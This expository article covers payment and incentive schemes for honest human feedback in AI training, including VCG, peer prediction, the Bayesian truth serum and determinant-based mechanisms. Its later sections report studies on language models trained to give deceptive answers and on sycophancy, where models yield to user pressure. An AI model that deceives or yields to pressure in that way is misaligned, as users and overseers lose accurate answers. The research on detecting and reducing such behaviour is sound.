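Honesty is best for both raters if they believe the odds are equal. But if rater 1 would gain 3 and thinks there is only a 20% chance that rater 2's loss is 2, claiming 3 has an expected benefit of 0.6 and costs 1, so rater 1 does better to claim 1. Under VCG, rater 1 would pay 2 only if the jokes were adopted, so honesty would be best whatever rater 1 believed. However, VCG collects 1.75 on average from the two raters, while choosing well is worth only 0.25 to them in total.

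Payments therefore make Bayesian incentive compatibility considerably more useful. Without them, it led back to dictatorship under many beliefs. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) points out that payments allow it to achieve both the best total and a balanced budget, provided that the designer knows the prior and the participants share it. VCG's rules don't depend on any prior, so *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (2026) calls it prior-free.

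A balanced budget may still leave some participants worse off than if they had stayed out. Rater 2's claim triggers a payment of 1.5 half the time. With that payment included, rater 1 expects to lose 0.75 if their gain is 1 and 0.25 if it is 3. Rater 1 would avoid this loss by staying out, since there would then be no jokes and no payments. *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws* (2013) cites a simple trading problem in which no mechanism can combine the best total, honesty in equilibrium, willing participation and a budget without a deficit.

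### Who could pay

Charges are most plausible for organisations that share a model and its costs. Sun and colleagues have in mind departments of a company, or hospitals in one city with different specialities. Such groups already expect to pay, have budgets measured in money, and are few enough that the company training the model can do an extra training run for each.

Charges are poorly suited to hired raters. A contractor who doesn't care how the model turns out gets zero reward from every outcome, so any charge leaves them worse off. Their best response is to report no preference. That report is truthful in the theorem's sense, but it doesn't give the company the judgement of quality it wants. Paying raters for careful work is a separate problem. Park and colleagues suggest that companies could lower individual raters' pay, or that a government could impose the charges as taxes, but their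 experiments don't test either idea.

VCG also does little against groups that coordinate. Suppose two participants would each gain 1 from x and a third would lose 5. If everyone is honest, x loses. But if the first two both claim a gain of 10, x wins and neither pays anything, because x would still have won if either one had not taken part. One person with two accounts could do the same. A company can count its departments more easily than a public consultation can count the people behind its accounts.

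The strongest reason not to charge the public is that influence would follow wealth. Suppose a poor user needs a chatbot to explain benefit claims in plain language and would pay at most $20 for it, while a rich user mildly prefers a terser style and would pay $100. VCG chooses the terse style and charges the rich user $20. It maximises total willingness to pay, which measures need only if a dollar matters equally to everyone. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends Roberts' theorem to people for whom money does not have a constant value. In its setting, if participants may never lose by taking part and never receive money, the only deterministic rules that can make honesty a dominant strategy are affine maximisers of willingness to pay.

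*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes an advertising auction in which each advertiser submits a language model and a bid, and the bids determine how much each model contributes to the next word. An advertiser who bids three times as much as its only rival gets three-quarters of the weight. That may be reasonable for an advertisement that promotes both a hotel and an airline, but few people would want a chatbot's treatment of abortion or immigration to depend on bids.

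The weights in an affine maximiser can partly correct for wealth. If the developer gives the poor user ten times the weight of the rich one, plain language wins by 200 to 100, and the poor user pays $10. Honest reporting remains a dominant strategy as long as the weights don't depend on anything the participants report. The developer would need to learn people's incomes from another source, because anyone asked directly would have a reason to claim to be poor.

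## Paying raters when their reports agree

Hired raters who don't care how a model turns out have no reason to steer it, but without monitoring they will give random answers to save effort, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues. A company could check their work if it had the correct answers, but it has none for questions such as which of two condolence messages is kinder. In peer prediction, the company instead pays each rater by a formula that compares their report with those of other raters, called peers.

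### Paying for a match

Suppose two raters compare the same responses, X and Y, and each earns $1 if they choose the same one. Your own preference is evidence about your peer's, because a response that impressed you probably impressed others too. If your peer is honest, your expected pay might look like this:

| | Chance that your peer says X | Pay for saying X | Pay for saying Y |
|---|---|---|---|
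| Case 1, you prefer X | 0.7 | $0.70 | $0.30 |
| Case 1, you prefer Y | 0.4 | $0.40 | $0.60 |
| Case 2, you prefer X | 0.8 | $0.80 | $0.20 |
| Case 2, you prefer Y | 0.6 | $0.60 | $0.40 |

In case 1, raters expect to earn the most by reporting honestly, whichever response they prefer, so truthful reporting is an equilibrium. In case 2, a rater who prefers Y expects to earn more by saying X. Before reading the responses, this rater would have put the chance of a peer saying X at 75%. Preferring Y lowers that estimate to 60%, so a peer is still more likely to say X than Y. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one, and so will not report the problem if paid for agreeing.

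Case 1 has a problem too, because it is also an equilibrium for everyone to say X regardless of what they think. Nobody gains by changing their answer, and each rater earns $1 every time, whereas honest raters earn $0.66 on average and have to read the responses. Theorists call such an equilibrium uninformative, because the reports contain no information about the raters' preferences.

### Scoring the prediction behind a report

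Miller and colleagues solve the problem in case 2 by paying for accurate predictions instead of matches. The company turns your report into a prediction of your peer's report, then pays you according to how accurate it was. In case 2, a report of X becomes a prediction that your peer has an 80% chance of saying X, and a report of Y becomes a prediction that this chance is 60%.

The payment follows a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives you the highest expected score when the prediction matches your real belief. One such formula, the quadratic rule, takes twice the probability that the prediction gave to your peer's actual report and subtracts the sum of the squared probabilities:

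| Your report | Score if your peer says X | Score if your peer says Y | Expected score if you prefer X | Expected score if you prefer Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.92 | −0.28 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Y | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Honest reporting now beats lying by 0.08, whichever response you prefer. You don't have to calculate anything, but you have to trust the company to make the right prediction from your report, which requires it to know the prior that the raters share. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating this prior from past ratings and letting raters report their own beliefs if these differ from the company's.

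Honest reporting is still only one equilibrium. If everyone says X, each rater scores 0.92, compared with an average of 0.64 for honest raters. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows how to make honest reporting the best-paying equilibrium, partly by choosing the scoring rule carefully. That choice is not enough if there are two possible answers and a rater's pay depends only on their own report and one peer's. For honesty to be a rater's best choice, matching the peer must always pay more than giving the other answer. Honest raters sometimes disagree, so they always earn less on average than they would if everyone gave the same one of the two answers, whichever pays more for a match.

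The payments also have to make reading worth the effort. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves honesty optimal, so the company can scale up the payments until reading is worthwhile, but this can be expensive. In case 2, a rater who always says X without reading scores 0.62 on average, only 0.02 less than an honest one. If reading takes 10 cents' worth of effort, each point has to be worth at least $5. If the company also wants no payment to fall below zero, it has to pay an average of $4.60 per comparison. A cheaper rule for this case, which pays $0.67 for a match on X, $2 for a match on Y and nothing for a mismatch, makes reading equally worthwhile for an average of $0.60.

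These guarantees concern expected scores and assume that raters value each extra point equally. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) objects that companies often prefer pay schemes that break this assumption. Suppose the company in case 2 gives a bonus for any score above 0.8. A rater who prefers Y has no chance of the bonus if they answer honestly, but a 60% chance if they say X. The paper therefore studies a stronger condition, under which honesty is best for any pay that rises with the score. It finds that no earlier mechanism naturally meets this condition without strong assumptions, and proposes one that does when there are two possible answers.

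### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes the need for the company to know the prior. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts how the other raters will answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, describe the score as the sum of two parts. One part rewards accurate predictions. The other is

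log(share of raters who gave your answer / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than the raters predicted.

Suppose that in case 2, 70% of a large group say X and 30% say Y. Those who prefer X predict that 20% will say Y, and those who prefer Y predict 40%. The geometric mean of the predictions for Y is about 25%, so Y is surprisingly common. Raters who said Y score 0.20 on this part, and those who said X score −0.05.

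This rewards honesty because people treat their own preference as evidence about the group. Someone who prefers Y therefore expects the other raters' predictions of Y's popularity to be too low. The argument still requires the raters to share a prior and to be honest. It also requires a very large group, although later versions work for small ones. The method doubles the work, because each rater has to make a prediction as well as a choice.

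If the two parts have equal weight, the raters' scores add up to zero whatever they report. A group that agrees to answer X and predict that everyone will answer X therefore earns as much as an honest group, with less effort.

### Comparing answers across several questions

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh showed that a company can discourage blind agreement by giving raters several similar questions. A rater earns a bonus when their answer matches a peer's answer to the same question and pays a penalty when it matches a peer's answer to a different question. If everyone always says X, the bonus and the penalty cancel out. In case 1, honest raters agree 66% of the time on the same question and 51% on different ones, so they earn 0.15 on average. The rule also works in case 2, where a rater who prefers Y expects 0.15 from saying Y and −0.15 from saying X.

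Honesty is still only an equilibrium here, because the company has no evidence except the peers' reports. If your peer always swapped the two labels, you would earn more by swapping yours too. To make honesty best whatever the peer does, the company has to reward any consistent relationship between two raters' answers, including consistent disagreement. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) gives a payment rule that does this with only a few questions.

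With two possible answers, X and Y, four questions are enough. The company splits the questions into two groups. For each group, it multiplies the number of times both raters said X by the number of times both said Y, then subtracts the product of the two disagreement counts (rater 1 said X and rater 2 said Y, and the reverse). The result is the determinant of the group's two-by-two table of counts. Each rater's pay is the product of the two groups' determinants.

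Suppose two raters answer ten questions. In the first five, both say X on two questions and both say Y on two. In the other five, both say X on three questions and both say Y on one. On the remaining question in each group, rater 1 says X and rater 2 says Y.

| Rater 1's strategy | First determinant | Second determinant | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Swaps every answer | −4 | −3 | 12 |
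| Always says X | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proof uses a property of determinants. Suppose you say X with probability a when you prefer X and with probability b when you prefer Y. Each expected determinant is then a − b times its value under honest reporting, so your expected pay is multiplied by (a − b)². This factor is at most 1 and doesn't depend on what your peer does. If you report half of your Ys as Xs, your expected pay falls to a quarter of what honest reporting would earn.

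### In what sense honesty is dominant

Kong calls the mechanism "dominantly truthful" because honesty gives the highest expected pay whatever strategies the other raters use. Honesty only ties for best if the others' answers carry no information, because expected pay is then zero. It also ties with swapping every label. For honesty to be strictly better than anything except such relabelling, a rater must believe that at least one peer with related preferences is honest. Flat pay would also make honesty tie for best, so *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) stresses that the definition must also require honesty to be strictly better under some conditions.

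This is still weaker than strategyproofness, because if you knew what your peer had written, copying it would often pay more than being honest. Kong rules this out by assuming that raters don't communicate, so your answers can be related to your peer's only through what you both think of the responses.

Kong also assumes that the questions are independent and look alike in advance, and that each rater uses the same strategy for all of them. A rater who reads short answers carefully and guesses on long ones violates the last assumption. But raters don't need to share a prior, and the company doesn't need to know one.

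The most important assumption for paid raters is that they already know what they think. If forming a judgement takes effort, no payment of this kind can make effort a dominant strategy. When nobody else reads, your answers can't be related to theirs, so reading takes time and earns you nothing. Careful reading can therefore be your best strategy only if you expect others to read too. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) points out that the determinant doesn't necessarily give the strongest incentive to read. Partly for this reason, later work by Kong gives designers a wider choice of measures.

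### Payments for pairwise comparisons

Raters who compare different pairs of responses answer different questions, but their answers are related. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will probably beat C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this regularity to set raters' pay. Suppose you compare A with B. The company finds one peer who compared C with B and another who compared C with A. If A is better than B, then C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. You therefore earn a bonus if you agree with the first peer, meaning that you both favour the first response in your respective pairs or both favour the second. You pay an equal penalty if you agree with the second peer.

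If A really is better than B and the peers make no mistakes, there are three equally likely orders:

| Order, best first | First peer picks | Second peer picks | Pay for saying A | Pay for saying B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | C | C | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | C | A | 2 | −2 |
| A, B, C | B | A | 0 | 0 |

A rater earns 2/3 on average by reporting honestly and loses 2/3 by lying. Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium in which any other report strictly lowers a rater's expected pay. Among equilibria in which all raters use the same strategy, none pays more than honesty, and only relabelling the answers pays as much. The result covers the Bradley–Terry model. The payment scheme needs at most six times as many distinct comparisons as the company would otherwise collect, and each rater has to judge only one pair. In tests on people's sushi preferences and music listening,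 which don't fully satisfy the assumptions, the payments still favoured honesty.

The theorem treats disagreement as noise around a shared order of quality. It also leaves out effort, which Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, include alongside honesty in a model built to match the assumptions of reward modelling. They define three properties that a payment scheme should have:

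- **Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility.** As the name suggests, raters should not be able to settle on answers that ignore the responses.
- **ω-Bayes–Nash Incentive Compatibility.** This is a version of truth as an equilibrium, with a parameter ω.
- **Effort Competitiveness.** This concerns whether effort pays off for raters.

Manyika and colleagues also propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has all three properties. So far they have contributed a model and a set of goals. Among payments designed for comparisons, the one in *Carrot and Stick* is better supported, although the paper proves less than Manyika and colleagues hope to.

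### Weighting raters by past accuracy

A company can also reward raters with influence instead of money. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study a company that updates its model repeatedly, for example every week. For each pair of responses, raters report a probability that the first is better, and the company takes a weighted average of their reports. It then deploys the model and learns from customers which response they preferred, which provides an outside check that peer prediction lacks.

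After each round, the company multiplies a rater's weight by

1 − α × (average squared error),

where α sets how quickly weights fall. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so honesty keeps a rater's expected weight as high as possible. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 expects an error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1. With five raters and 100 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.12. A rater with an average error of 0.1 then ends up with roughly 12 times the weight of one with an error of 0.3.

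Hao and Duan prove that the total squared error exceeds that of the best single rater by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average gap per round shrinks towards zero. With equal weights, the average gap may never approach zero. They confirm this in a simulation with randomly generated raters and customer preferences.

The proof assumes that raters want as much total weight as possible, but their influence depends on their share of everyone's weight. The assumption also doesn't fit a rater who wants a particular model. Such a rater could report accurately for months to build up weight and then use it on the one topic they care about. The choice of goal also explains why Hao and Duan find that the median rewards misreporting. They assume that raters want the rule to select their own report, whereas the standard result for medians assumes that raters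 want an outcome close to their ideal.

### Peer prediction for language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models instead of people. Several models, the participants, answer a question. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. The second participant's score is the increase in the log probability. For instance, if its answer raises the estimate from 10% to 20%, it scores 0.69. No one has to supply a correct answer, and the expert can be much weaker than the participants.

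Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share a prior, honest reporting by participants and experts is a Bayesian equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected score. If their priors differ, honesty is still an approximate equilibrium in a large enough pool drawn from the same population. The required pool can be very large. The formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts when the differences are moderate (both of the theorem's constants equal 1), there are four possible answers, the tolerated gain from misreporting is 0.1 and the chance of failure is 5%.

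The training experiment used four participants and one expert. Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of each participant's size. It also worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when the size ratio was more than 100.

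Other results were less consistent. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model were compared, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with one pairing of expert and participant, but on only 44% with another. The correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. When at least half of four participants were deceptive, one expert gave the deceptive answers higher scores.

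Mytsyk and colleagues use the Bayesian truth serum to make a model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to give way to a user's opinion. The model answers the same true/false question many times, and each time it also predicts how all the answers will divide. Its truth serum score becomes the training reward. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from a user 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The model wasn't given the correct answers during training. This method can only make the model report its own belief more faithfully, so it won't correct a wrong belief.

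Mytsyk and colleagues compared four payment rules and found that only the two that pay more for rarer answers reduced sycophancy. They conjecture that this premium matters more than whether truthful reporting is the best-paying equilibrium.

### Minority opinions

A common objection to paying for agreement is that it penalises people with unusual views. Simple matching does, since it can make lying the best choice for anyone who prefers the less popular response. The quadratic rule makes honesty their best choice again, but in case 2 it still pays them less, with an expected score of 0.52 for raters who prefer Y and 0.68 for those who prefer X. The bonus-and-penalty rule pays them more, with 0.15 for raters who prefer Y and 0.05 for those who prefer X, because agreement on a rare answer is less likely to be a coincidence.

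Raters who know their tastes are unusual are harder to accommodate. Suppose a rater in case 2 prefers Y but knows from experience that 80% of the others will say X. Under the quadratic rule, this rater expects 0.60 from honestly reporting Y and 0.68 from saying X. Miller and colleagues recommend modelling different types of rater separately, which requires a record long enough to tell the types apart.

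Kong's payment protects raters whose tastes are the exact opposite of their peers', because it rewards consistent disagreement as much as agreement. But it can't protect a rater who judges by a different standard. If one rater chooses the warmer response while everyone else chooses the shorter one, and warmth and length are unrelated, that rater earns nothing on average and looks to the company just like someone tossing a coin. This is a serious weakness for a developer who wants feedback from many kinds of people, because those whose views add the most new information may earn the least.

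### Raters who also care about the model

Large enough payments can outweigh a rater's interest in the model. Miller and colleagues consider reviewers with conflicts of interest and show that the company can scale up the scores until honesty is worth more than the outside gain. In case 2, honesty is worth 0.08 points, so if a false label is worth $1 to a rater, each point must be worth more than $12.50. The difference between the best and worst possible payments for a single comparison is then $15. That is an expensive way to overcome a small interest in the model, and the company has to guess how large the interest is.

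Coordinated groups are a bigger problem because their members agree with one another. Suppose that in case 1, some raters always say Y to steer the model. Once they make up more than 29% of the pool, simple matching gives an otherwise honest rater who prefers X a financial reason to say Y too, even if that rater has no interest in steering the model.

The bonus-and-penalty rule prevents this, because always saying Y earns nothing and honesty remains best for everyone else who wants only the money. But a campaign can follow a subtler rule, such as always choosing the response that is kinder to its party. Its members then agree perfectly on each question, while their answers vary from one question to the next, as careful raters' answers would. If the campaign's rule picks each label half the time and is unrelated to what honest raters prefer, its members earn more than honest raters once they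 make up about 23% of the pool.
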